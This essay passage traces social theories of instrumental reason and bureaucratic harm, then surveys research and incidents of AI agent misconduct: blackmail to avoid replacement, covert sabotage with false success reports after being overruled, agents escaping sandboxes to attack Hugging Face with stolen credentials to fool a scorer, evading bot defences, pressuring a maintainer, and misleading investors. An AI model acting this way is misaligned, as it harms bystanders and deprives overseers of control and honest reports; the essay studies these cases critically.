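The anthology section *Theoretical Genealogies* reprints Weber's chapter on bureaucracy, which describes trained officials who follow general rules, keep written files and answer to a superior. They deal with cases "without regard for persons", a phrase Weber also applied to the market, and work *sine ira et studio* (without anger or partiality). Weber wrote that a bureaucracy comes closer to perfection the more completely it removes love and hatred from official business.

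Weber saw advantages in officials applying one rule to everybody. Under the old lords, a petitioner depended on sympathy and favour, so someone without friends at court might get nothing. An official bound by a rule cannot refuse a pension because he dislikes the applicant's religion. But Weber thought that formal equality did little for people without property, who wanted the law to make up for differences in wealth rather than ignore them. Robodebt treated everyone equally in this formal sense, since it averaged every recipient's income in the same way.

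Weber can therefore explain how someone can routinely do harm without ill will. He is less help with the rubber agents in the Congo or the soldiers in Colombia, because part of the trouble there was that the organisations were not bureaucratic enough by his standard. His official receives a fixed salary and does not treat the office as a source of income to exploit. Weber warned that officials who keep a share of what they collect face strong temptations. An agent whose pay depended on rubber, or a soldier who earned leave for a dead body, had a personal stake in the figures.

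In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) describe government use of AI as a continuation of what Weber called rationalisation, in which calculation replaces tradition and personal rule. They distinguish between the harm done by systems that fail to work as advertised and the harm done by systems that work "too well". In their thought experiment, a state uses AI to find the tax policy that most reduces economic inequality. The system succeeds, but it excludes other political values, overrides citizens' sense of what they owe each other, and undermines the idea that people govern themselves.

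Robodebt's main problem was that it did not work as advertised. Software that used each person's actual fortnightly earnings would not have produced the false debts. The objections to the tax system would remain even if its software were more accurate. Mökander and Schroeder do see one benefit in that system, because its designers would have to state the goal explicitly, which would let citizens examine and debate it. Colombians could not do this with the directive on rewards while it was secret.

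### Horkheimer on reason that cannot judge ends

Weber thought that people could learn from science how to get what they wanted, and what else would follow, but not what to want. The philosopher Max Horkheimer, who led the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, believed that Weber had given up too much. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) described how people had come to think of reason as a tool. He called this *subjective reason*, the ability to calculate probabilities and match the right means to a given end, which is close to the definition of an optimiser. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists had also believed in *objective reason*. They thought that the world had a rational order, and that a person could discover from it which ways of living were reasonable in themselves.

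Horkheimer argued that rational criticism eventually left people unable to use reason to judge ends. Thinkers used reason to attack superstition while relying on ideas such as justice, which they took to be true. The same kind of criticism later discredited those ideas too. Calling something reasonable then meant only that it was useful for something else, so people could compare two aims only as means to a third. The claim that justice is better than oppression came to seem as meaningless as the claim that red is more beautiful than blue.

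Horkheimer applied this to democracy. Suppose powerful businesses would profit from setting up a dictatorship. Someone can warn them that the attempt might fail or that the dictator might turn on them. But if they have a good chance of success and nothing to fear, Horkheimer wrote, nobody can oppose them with an argument founded on reason, and they would be foolish to hold back.

Bostrom takes a similar view of reason when he claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He presents this as a fact about possible minds. Horkheimer thought that this view of reason had come to prevail through a long historical process, which implies that people could come to reason differently.

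Horkheimer regrets the loss of arguments about ends but does not supply them. Belief in objective reason did not reliably protect people in the past either. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery and called the slave a living tool. People can also oppose cruelty without believing that reason condemns it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell denied that ethical judgements could be true in the way that factual ones are, but still insisted that some things are horrible. Horkheimer praised him for "the courage of inconsistency". But Russell had gone to prison in 1918 over his writing against the First World War, and he evidently did not need proof that the war was wrong in order to act.

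Horkheimer is more convincing about institutions than about individuals. An official may care a great deal about justice and still work in a department where the only question colleagues take seriously is whether a scheme will save money. The departments behind Robodebt, where hardly anyone asked whether it was legal, seem to have been like this.

### Did reason cause domination?

Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno went further in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which circulated in 1944 and appeared as a book in 1947. They used "enlightenment" to mean the whole human effort to escape fear by understanding and controlling nature, which they traced back to Greek myth. They argued that people who learn to master nature also learn to master each other and their own feelings.

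They illustrated this with the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can hear the song but cannot follow it, and they all survive. He has used his crew as instruments and treated his own longing as an obstacle.

In a chapter partly about the Marquis de Sade, Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that reasoning only about means provides no fundamental argument against murder. Many readers conclude that they thought reason itself led to tyranny. A 1998 essay from the Institute for Social Ecology reads them as arguing the reverse, that some people already dominated others and this reduced reason to an instrument. The essay quotes *Eclipse of Reason*, where Horkheimer attributes the human drive for power over the universe to "the structure of society" rather than to human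 nature. Adorno later wrote that what people complain of as too much rationality is really too little, because it perfects the means of control and neglects the goal of a rational human order.

If reasoning about means produces domination, we should be suspicious of careful calculation everywhere, including in a campaign against smallpox. If domination comes first, calculation should do the most harm where people cannot resist. The historical cases fit the second reading better, since planters already owned the people in their account books, and Chinese villagers could neither leave nor vote. Scott's point about populations too weak to resist also supports it.

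But *Dialectic of Enlightenment* covers so much, from Homer to Hollywood, that it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. The essay also acknowledges that the book stresses a basic similarity between fascism and capitalist democracy, so the book does not explain well why administration by targets did so much less harm in Australia than in Mao's China.

### Heidegger on people kept in stock

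The philosopher Martin Heidegger reached a view related to Horkheimer and Adorno's by another route. In his 1953 lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, he argued that modern technology is above all a way of seeing, in which everything appears as *Bestand*. The word is usually translated as "standing-reserve" and means stock held ready for use. Once there is a power station on the Rhine, for example, the river appears as a supplier of water pressure.

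Heidegger thought the same thing was happening to people. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works for an industry that needs cellulose to make paper. The paper becomes newspapers that shape their readers' opinions. In the terms used for the dam, the forester is an input and the readers are levers. Heidegger also cited the phrase "human resources" as evidence.

Weber describes a person who has an end and looks for means to it, whereas Heidegger describes people who accumulate means before anyone has decided what to use them for. Heidegger's description fits companies that collect customer data in case it turns out to be valuable. It also resembles the argument that resources are useful for almost any goal, but Heidegger was describing a period of history and did not prove anything about agents in general.

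Heidegger also held that nobody had chosen to see the world this way, which leaves nobody to blame for it. His account doesn't separate small harms from enormous ones either. In a 1949 lecture in Bremen, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. His comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that the men who ran the gas chambers intended to kill the people inside them, while farmers wanted to produce food.

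### Habermas on persuading and manipulating

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, thought his teachers had overlooked half of what reasoning involves. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguished action aimed at success from action aimed at understanding.

Suppose a hospital manager wants a nurse to work on Sunday. She can threaten to cut the nurse's hours, offer her double pay, or pretend that nobody else is free. In each case she acts *strategically*, because she treats the nurse's decision as a result to bring about. She can instead explain that two colleagues are ill and ask whether the nurse will help. The nurse may question whether that is true, whether the manager has any right to ask, or whether the manager is sincere, and the manager has to give reasons. Habermas calls this *communicative action*. They can also discuss whether the hospital should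 open that ward on Sundays at all. So people have not lost the ability to reason about ends, even if they often have no chance to use it.

The manager's lie works only if the nurse takes it for an honest explanation. Habermas concluded that manipulation depends on a general practice of sincere speech. His conclusion fits the language models that learned to manipulate simulated users for good ratings. Their answers looked like sincere advice, but training had selected those answers for winning approval.

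Habermas accepted that a large society cannot settle everything by discussion. Money and official power coordinate millions of strangers, and a shopper can buy bread without agreeing with the baker about its purpose. He objected when money and power took over activities that depend on mutual understanding, such as bringing up children or debating politics. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. His objection is more useful than a general complaint about calculation because it allows calculation where it does little harm.

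Habermas also argued that a total critique of reason undermines itself, because if all reasoning is disguised domination, then so is the reasoning in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, and nobody has grounds to believe it. The Institute for Social Ecology essay replies that Horkheimer and Adorno never rejected reason as a whole. They wrote in their preface that social freedom is inseparable from enlightened thought, and they expected reason to correct itself. If the essay is right about what they meant, Habermas's objection doesn't apply to them, but it still refutes the popular version of their thesis, which blames reason as such.

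Discussion protects only the people who take part in it. On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior German officials met in a villa at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. According to the surviving minutes, they shared information, raised difficulties and made suggestions. Habermas would not have called this communicative reason, because he thought that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it. His standard shows what was wrong with the meeting, but the victims could not enforce it.

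### Eichmann at his desk and in Argentina

Adolf Eichmann, who took the minutes at Wannsee, organised the trains that carried Jews to ghettos and death camps. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and a court in Jerusalem tried him the following year. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, reported on the trial for the *New Yorker* and published *Eichmann in Jerusalem* in 1963.

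Arendt had expected Eichmann to be a monster, but she saw a man who spoke in clichés. She wrote that he had no motives at all apart from an unusual eagerness to advance his career. She considered him thoughtless rather than stupid, meaning that he could not look at anything from another person's point of view. She called this the "banality of evil". She thought that he deserved to hang, and that obeying a policy of murder was the same as supporting it, though people often misread her as excusing him or calling him a mere cog.

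The historical evidence is against Arendt's view that Eichmann helped to kill millions while mainly wanting a promotion. If she were right, he would come close to being an example of someone who did large-scale harm without ill will. Bettina Stangneth, a German philosopher, studied the notes Eichmann wrote in Argentina and the conversations he recorded there in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), she describes a committed Nazi who was proud of his work. He told Sassen's circle that he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews he believed there were, because they would then have destroyed an enemy. His goal was itself hostile, since he counted every survivor as a failure.

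Eichmann had reason to boast to old Nazis in Argentina and to play the dull clerk in front of judges who could hang him, so his conduct during the war is better evidence than how he presented himself afterwards. Yaacov Lozowick, a former director of the archives at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, broadly agreed with Arendt when he began his research. After reading the files of Eichmann's department, he concluded in *Hitler's Bureaucrats* that its members were convinced antisemites who understood what they were doing, took the initiative and worked hard to overcome resistance.

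The American historian Christopher Browning thinks Arendt had an important idea but picked the wrong man to illustrate it. Many perpetrators really were the kind of person Eichmann pretended to be, which is partly why his act was believable.

### Bauman's bureaucracy and the men who shot people

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman made the broadest case for the role of reasoning only about means. He argued that modern civilisation was necessary for the Holocaust but not sufficient to cause it, and he rejected the comforting view that the Germans had lapsed into barbarism.

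Bauman described how a modern organisation can weaken moral inhibitions. It divides a task so that hardly anyone sees the whole. A clerk draws up a list, another books a train, and neither touches a victim. Each judges himself by whether he did his own job properly. He sees the people at the end of the process as quantities, such as the number of passengers in a wagon. Bauman cited Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 per cent gave the maximum shock when the stranger was in another room, but only 30 per cent did when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

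During the pogrom of November 1938, known as Kristallnacht, Nazi mobs killed about a hundred Jews. Bauman noted that at a hundred a day, killing six million people would take 164 years. He concluded that rage fades too quickly for murder on that scale, which requires an administration.

But much of the killing did not fit his model. Up to about two million victims died in shootings, often near their homes. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942, their commander told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at first. The men who shot stood beside their victims, and some came back covered in blood. Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent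 of those called upon to shoot kept going until they had killed about 1,500 people.

So distance cannot have been essential. Browning puts more weight on conformity, since a man who refused left the killing to his comrades and looked weak. He also mentions careers, deference to authority, the brutalising effect of war and years of racist propaganda. Another historian, Daniel Goldhagen, studied the same battalion and argued that its men killed because they hated Jews. On Browning's account, many of them needed no strong hatred of their own, though the policy they carried out was made by people who did hate Jews.

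Rwanda is further evidence against Bauman's claim that such killing needs a modern industrial bureaucracy. In about a hundred days in 1994, Hutu extremists and the people they mobilised killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, many of them with machetes. Local officials helped organise the killing, so Bauman was right that administration matters. However, neighbours also killed people they knew by name, without the distance that bureaucracy can put between killers and victims.

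### When the work of the victims did not matter

An optimiser that treats people as inputs has a reason to keep them alive while they are useful. In November 1941, Hinrich Lohse, who governed the German-occupied Baltic region, asked his ministry in Berlin whether he should have all Jews there killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in its armament factories. The ministry replied in December that economic considerations should play no part. German officials kept some Jewish labourers alive for a time and argued about how many, but under the policy their survival was a temporary exception.

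In the Holocaust, the Nazi leadership wanted the Jews dead and accepted losses to its own war effort to kill them. Bureaucrats then helped to find efficient means. The Holocaust shows that organisations can serve hatred and recruit people who do not share it, but it is not an example of mass harm without hostile goals.

Another Nazi policy comes closer. In the spring of 1941, German planners prepared to seize food from the Soviet Union to feed their army and the population at home. According to notes from a meeting that May, many millions of people would undoubtedly starve as a result. The planners gave no weight to the welfare of the people whose food they would take, much like the optimiser that reduces whatever its objective leaves out. But they disregarded Slavs because of Nazi ideology, and many Nazi leaders welcomed the deaths as a way to clear land for German settlers. The plan combined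 indifference with hostility, and historians cannot measure precisely how much of each was involved.

### Are fanatics the greater danger?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics, rather than indifferent systems, were behind most of the worst atrocities of the last two centuries. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means. It identifies fanatical ideologies as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800, and attributes the other two mainly to greed (the deaths in Leopold's Congo) and competition between states (the First World War). It attributes 69 per cent of all deaths from mass violence in its data to fanatical actors, 16 per cent to non-fanatical ones and under 3 per cent to democracies.

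These figures seriously challenge anyone who cites history as evidence that indifference is the main danger. But they depend heavily on what the essay counts. It counts only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or pandemics, so it excludes much of the harm we would expect narrow goals to cause. Because it starts in 1800, it also omits most of the deaths in the Atlantic slave trade and the Arab and Islamic slave trade, each of which it says killed over 15 million people. Reclassifying the Chinese famine alone could move tens of millions of deaths from one category to another.

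Intentional killing often doesn't reveal what people want for its own sake, though the essay justifies its focus by claiming that it does. A man may kill a witness to stop him testifying, and Colombian soldiers killed to earn leave. To learn whether a killer has a hostile goal, we have to ask whether he would still have killed if he had gained nothing else from it. The ministry's reply to Lohse is strong evidence that the killers in the Holocaust would have.

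The essay also predicts that as technology improves, people will suffer less from accidents and disease, so the values of whoever holds power will matter more. In the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a reply adds that a "pure conqueror" has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever, whereas a fanatic may. The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 per cent of those in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently favoured eternal punishment, saying that people should create hell if it does not exist, that evil people should suffer there forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was between 19 and 25 per cent. The survey suggests that hostile goals are common enough to worry about, although it is easy to tick a box and few of these people would act on their answers.

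The argument about conquerors is more about suffering than survival. A conqueror who does not care about people has no wish to torment them, but he may kill them by taking the land they live on. Better technology would not prevent these deaths, because they would result from a plan that worked.

Fanatics and narrow optimisers both refuse to weigh their end against anything else, and both will use any means to reach it. Some safeguards, such as courts and divided power, can therefore work against both. The two differ in whether harming particular people is part of the end. Trade and bargaining are therefore likely to work better with an indifferent opponent, who loses nothing by sparing people if they offer enough in return.

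### Two ideas of rationality

Economists and philosophers who study decisions use the word "rational" differently from Horkheimer. *Rationality, economy, and society* (2012), which compares Weber with the approach now standard, calls rationality one of the most important concepts in the social sciences. In decision theory, an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent and it chooses what best satisfies them, given its beliefs. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some score. The theorem does not restrict what the score measures, so both generous and selfish agents can meet the conditions.

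Suppose an official expects a batch of debt notices to recover A$600,000 that people owe and A$400,000 that they do not. If she counts only money recovered, the batch scores 1,000,000 and she sends it. If she counts only money owed and subtracts three dollars for every dollar wrongly taken, it scores 600,000 − 1,200,000 = −600,000 and she does not. Each choice maximises expected value under its own way of counting, so both are rational by the standards of decision theory. Horkheimer wanted a kind of reason that people could use to judge which way of counting was better.

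Horkheimer was therefore criticising a historical condition, in which institutions treat their ends as settled and people lose the habit of questioning them. He was not objecting to expected-value calculations as such, since the official who protects people from false debts also makes one. The condition he criticised can vary from one department to another, and people can change it by giving a court or a union the power to object. Consistency of preferences, by contrast, is a formal property with no history, so it would make no sense to campaign against it.

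Confusing the mathematical theory with the social theory can lead to two mistakes. One is to think that every system that maximises a score must treat people as material, although the score may include their welfare. The other is to infer from the mathematics that narrow goals are natural or inevitable, when a minister or a company chose them. The theorems describe what follows when an objective leaves people out, while Weber and his successors help to explain why so many objectives do, and why the staff who notice may keep quiet.

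These theorists' remedies also assume that people can come to doubt the end they are pursuing. Officials in the Robodebt scheme could have asked whether the debts were legal, and some of Battalion 101's men did refuse to shoot. A machine that optimises a fixed objective might discuss such doubts intelligently without changing what it does. Finding out whether present AI systems behave this way requires experiments, because neither sociology nor decision theory can settle the question.

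## What AI agents have done to people who stood between them and a task

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails, editing files or running programs, and that works through many steps to complete a task somebody has set. Researchers have built tests in which a person stands in an agent's way, and in 2026 agents also interfered with real people and companies that had nothing to do with their tasks. The harm is tiny compared with that of a famine. But researchers can study agents in ways they can't study human decision-makers, by running the same agent again with one condition changed and reading the reasoning it wrote along the way.

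### Blackmailing an executive

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model handling a fictional company's email read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in up to 96 per cent of cases, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

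The executive was an obstacle, and the model tried to blackmail him into changing his mind, which could work only if he stayed in his job. The model threatened him deliberately, although nothing in the scenario gave it a reason to dislike him.

The set-up was highly artificial, because Anthropic had given the model a secret it could use for blackmail and almost no other options. In one variation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was a test.

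heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. If so, the models may have been imitating familiar stories rather than working out that blackmail would serve a goal. But they rarely if ever blackmailed anyone when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, so the incentive mattered too.

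According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But how a model is trained to avoid blackmail matters. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data by training a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas.

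In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an agent on a research team had objected to an experiment that would stop another model from saying it withdrew its consent, and the project lead had overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. It hid this from the team in 11 of those runs, once by making the experiment use blank data and then reporting success. Ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes openly blocked or altered the work.

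The agent in this case deceived its colleagues because it had a moral objection to what they were doing. The project lead was an obstacle, but the agent's goal was not narrow in the usual sense.

### Tasks an agent should have dropped

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer and whose only goal was to finish the task they were given. The team, from Microsoft, NVIDIA and the University of California, Riverside, wrote 90 tasks and refined them until they reliably brought out *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue a user's goal whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible.

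In one task, the user asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on John Doe's post. The file contains a death threat, and the agent posts it. Shayegani and colleagues note that the agent would have refused if the user had typed the same threat into the instruction. John Doe is a bystander, because the agent would complete its task equally well if the file contained birthday wishes. In another task, the user wants to send colleagues the notes for a meeting, and the agent sends the whole document, including private notes.

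On average across nine models, agents set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 set out to do it least often, in 63.3 per cent of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 most often, in 95.5 per cent. Two small models carried it out in only about a fifth of tasks, mostly because they weren't capable enough to finish. Instructions to consider safety, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

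When given tasks that were traps, agents set out to perform potentially harmful actions 80 per cent of the time. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, misread this result and reported that agents perform such actions that often. Some of the tasks could not have harmed anyone, such as searching YouTube for a video uploaded 46 years ago.

### Teams that stopped writing to objectors

Bauman described how an organisation can divide a task so that hardly anyone sees the whole of it. Something similar can happen in a team of AI agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business plan, and were based on real cases in which US agencies had taken action against a company. The other two were to produce software.

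Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 wrote plans that scored higher for business value and lower for ethics than those by single agents. On an ethics scale from 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average, partly because they refused more often. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For example, plans to sell more painkillers scored 5.16 when a single agent wrote them and 3.42 when a team did. A language model scored the plans, but people who rated a sample also judged the teams' plans less ethical.

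One of the software tasks was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Teams wrote most of the cheapest programs, which also missed the most cases. The patients were records in a dataset, but a hospital that used such a program would save money by leaving sick people untreated, and their deaths would be a side effect that added nothing to the saving.

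The manager agents split each job into parts and tended to leave ethical limits out of the instructions for each part. An agent told only to project revenue did not check where the revenue would come from. In the business tasks, some agents objected by email. The other agents on their team ignored them and then dropped them from later emails, without any penalty to the team.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed for the business plans and the sepsis task. It did not shrink in a task that rewarded a news service for page views, where false stories tended to get more views. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1, for example, scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

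### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way.

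*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Two of the three work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts.

An agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and found a way to leave a message there asking for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, using flaws in the company's software and login credentials that people had exposed online. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, accessed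 a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents already knew how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore wanted to find out how the scorer worked and fool it. Early accounts, such as one in The Indian Express (2026), said instead that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30.

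OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they attacked another company to get past a check that did not exist. Like the Colombian colonels, they were working for the score rather than for what it was supposed to measure.

Hugging Face's staff and customers were bystanders whose machines and data were useful to the agents. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On 13 July the company locked the agents out. Some of those still running just waited, and one told the others that the route was closed.

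Wijk and colleagues had too many long transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read them and classify the agents' motives. They caught it making mistakes and suspect that it described the agents too charitably, but they did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

### One refusal and one veto

Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

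A third agent had found a way to send email and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked for permission on the message board, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. The third agent accepted the veto.

Such misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Some thought reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one.

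### A zoo entrance and a rejected contribution

Later in 2026, researchers calling themselves Swarmchasers reported on agents running on a cloud platform operated by the Chinese technology company Tencent. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, the agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They tried to get around the protections against automated visitors on Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba, and probed protected systems. The researchers found no evidence that the agents got into any private systems. Tencent said the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models.

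The researchers managed to contact the agents and let a *New York Times* reporter question them. The agents said they were trying to answer users' questions as accurately as possible. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits what the agents were doing. Amap's defences were the only obstacle to the task, and its staff and customers were bystanders.

Lynch and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent targeted a person. The agent had offered a piece of code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs, and the volunteer who maintained the program turned it down. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Like the executive in Anthropic's test, he was blocking an agent's task and the agent tried to pressure him, but he was a real person whose reputation could suffer.

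### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Thorstad treats GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours as a sign that language models understand morality. He draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argue that such models are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad also suggested that GPT-4o collect keys without opening the chests, as a simpler agent had done, and GPT-4o explained why that would defeat the purpose of the game.

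The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that a model can understand a norm and break it anyway. They had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many of them wrote that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. If someone had asked one of them in a chat whether an agent may break into another company to pass a test, it would probably have said no.

The same model can also behave differently from one run to the next. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. In one run, it sent 11 investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then drafted a reply to one of them that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and removed that payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a second run, it recognised that the figure would mislead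 investors and declined to send it. In a third, it warned the investors without telling the founder.

Some failures come earlier, when an agent does not notice that a norm applies. The agent that posted a death threat may not have considered what it was copying. But Shayegani and colleagues also saw agents act against their own reasoning, or justify an action solely by the user's request. Better understanding would help an agent that overlooks a problem, but it would do less for one that describes the problem correctly and carries on.

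Some evidence also supports Thorstad. The veto on emailing a stranger was a norm that worked. Anthropic's results suggest that models which learn to reason about other people's dilemmas behave better in their own, so understanding may affect conduct if developers train for it. Thorstad's main conclusion also concerns the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is far from using a stolen password to pass a test. These cases weaken his reason for that conclusion more than the conclusion itself, because a model's answers about a norm have been a poor guide to its actions during a difficult task.

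### Are these agents paperclip maximisers?

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, Salib and Goldstein (2025) argued that the classic picture of an AI consuming the world to make paperclips does not fit language models. These models learned by imitating human text, so their goals look roughly human, and they do not seem to maximise anything.

Some agents on the message board sacrificed their own scores for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing and could only produce information for the rest. One still had a very large budget of computing time and hesitated to end its run, but agreed after other agents urged it to. Many joined the attack without any clear idea of how it would help them, which looks more like people following a crowd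 than like optimisation.

The agents did harm because they were persistent and gave Hugging Face's rights too little weight, and neither requires an agent to be a maximiser. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators classified, 66 were seeking shared infrastructure or credentials in general. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this kind of resource-gathering.

Salib and Goldstein also warned that newer models might become less human-like. After learning to imitate text, reasoning models are trained a second time, with rewards for correct answers, much as game-playing programs learn from winning. OpenAI's report gives some support for this warning. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that Wijk and colleagues call "highly-persistent". It had trained while agents were already leaving one another messages and getting onto the internet without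 permission. On 12 May, for instance, an agent that could not open a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. It is unclear whether training rewarded such behaviour, and the outside investigators did not look into how it arose.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see little evidence so far that agents have lasting goals of their own. As The Indian Express reported in September, they point out that the agents were still trying to complete tasks that people had given them, and that people could intervene. The researcher Eryk Salvaggio objects that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish. These points count against the idea that the machines are rebelling, but a system can still harm people while pursuing a goal that does not involve them, because somebody can have assigned it that goal.

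### How much the test conditions explain

Impossible tasks played a large part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually could not succeed honestly. This makes the case less typical, but people also set impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI itself did in May when it gave agents work that depended on files they could not reach. The question about the zoo may also be impossible, if no answer to it has been published.

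OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. They may well have, but blocking an attack doesn't keep an agent from attempting one. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company accepted that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer was not in a test.

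The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents one counts. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 per cent of them. But most of the others never saw the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Rare behaviour can also matter a lot when a company runs many agents at once. If each of 30,000 agents independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one will, and the rest can then use what it found. Small tests would miss behaviour this rare. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times per scenario, and even if a model never misbehaves in 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate of misbehaviour extends to about 16 per cent. But they had searched for scenarios that would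 produce failures, so their rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

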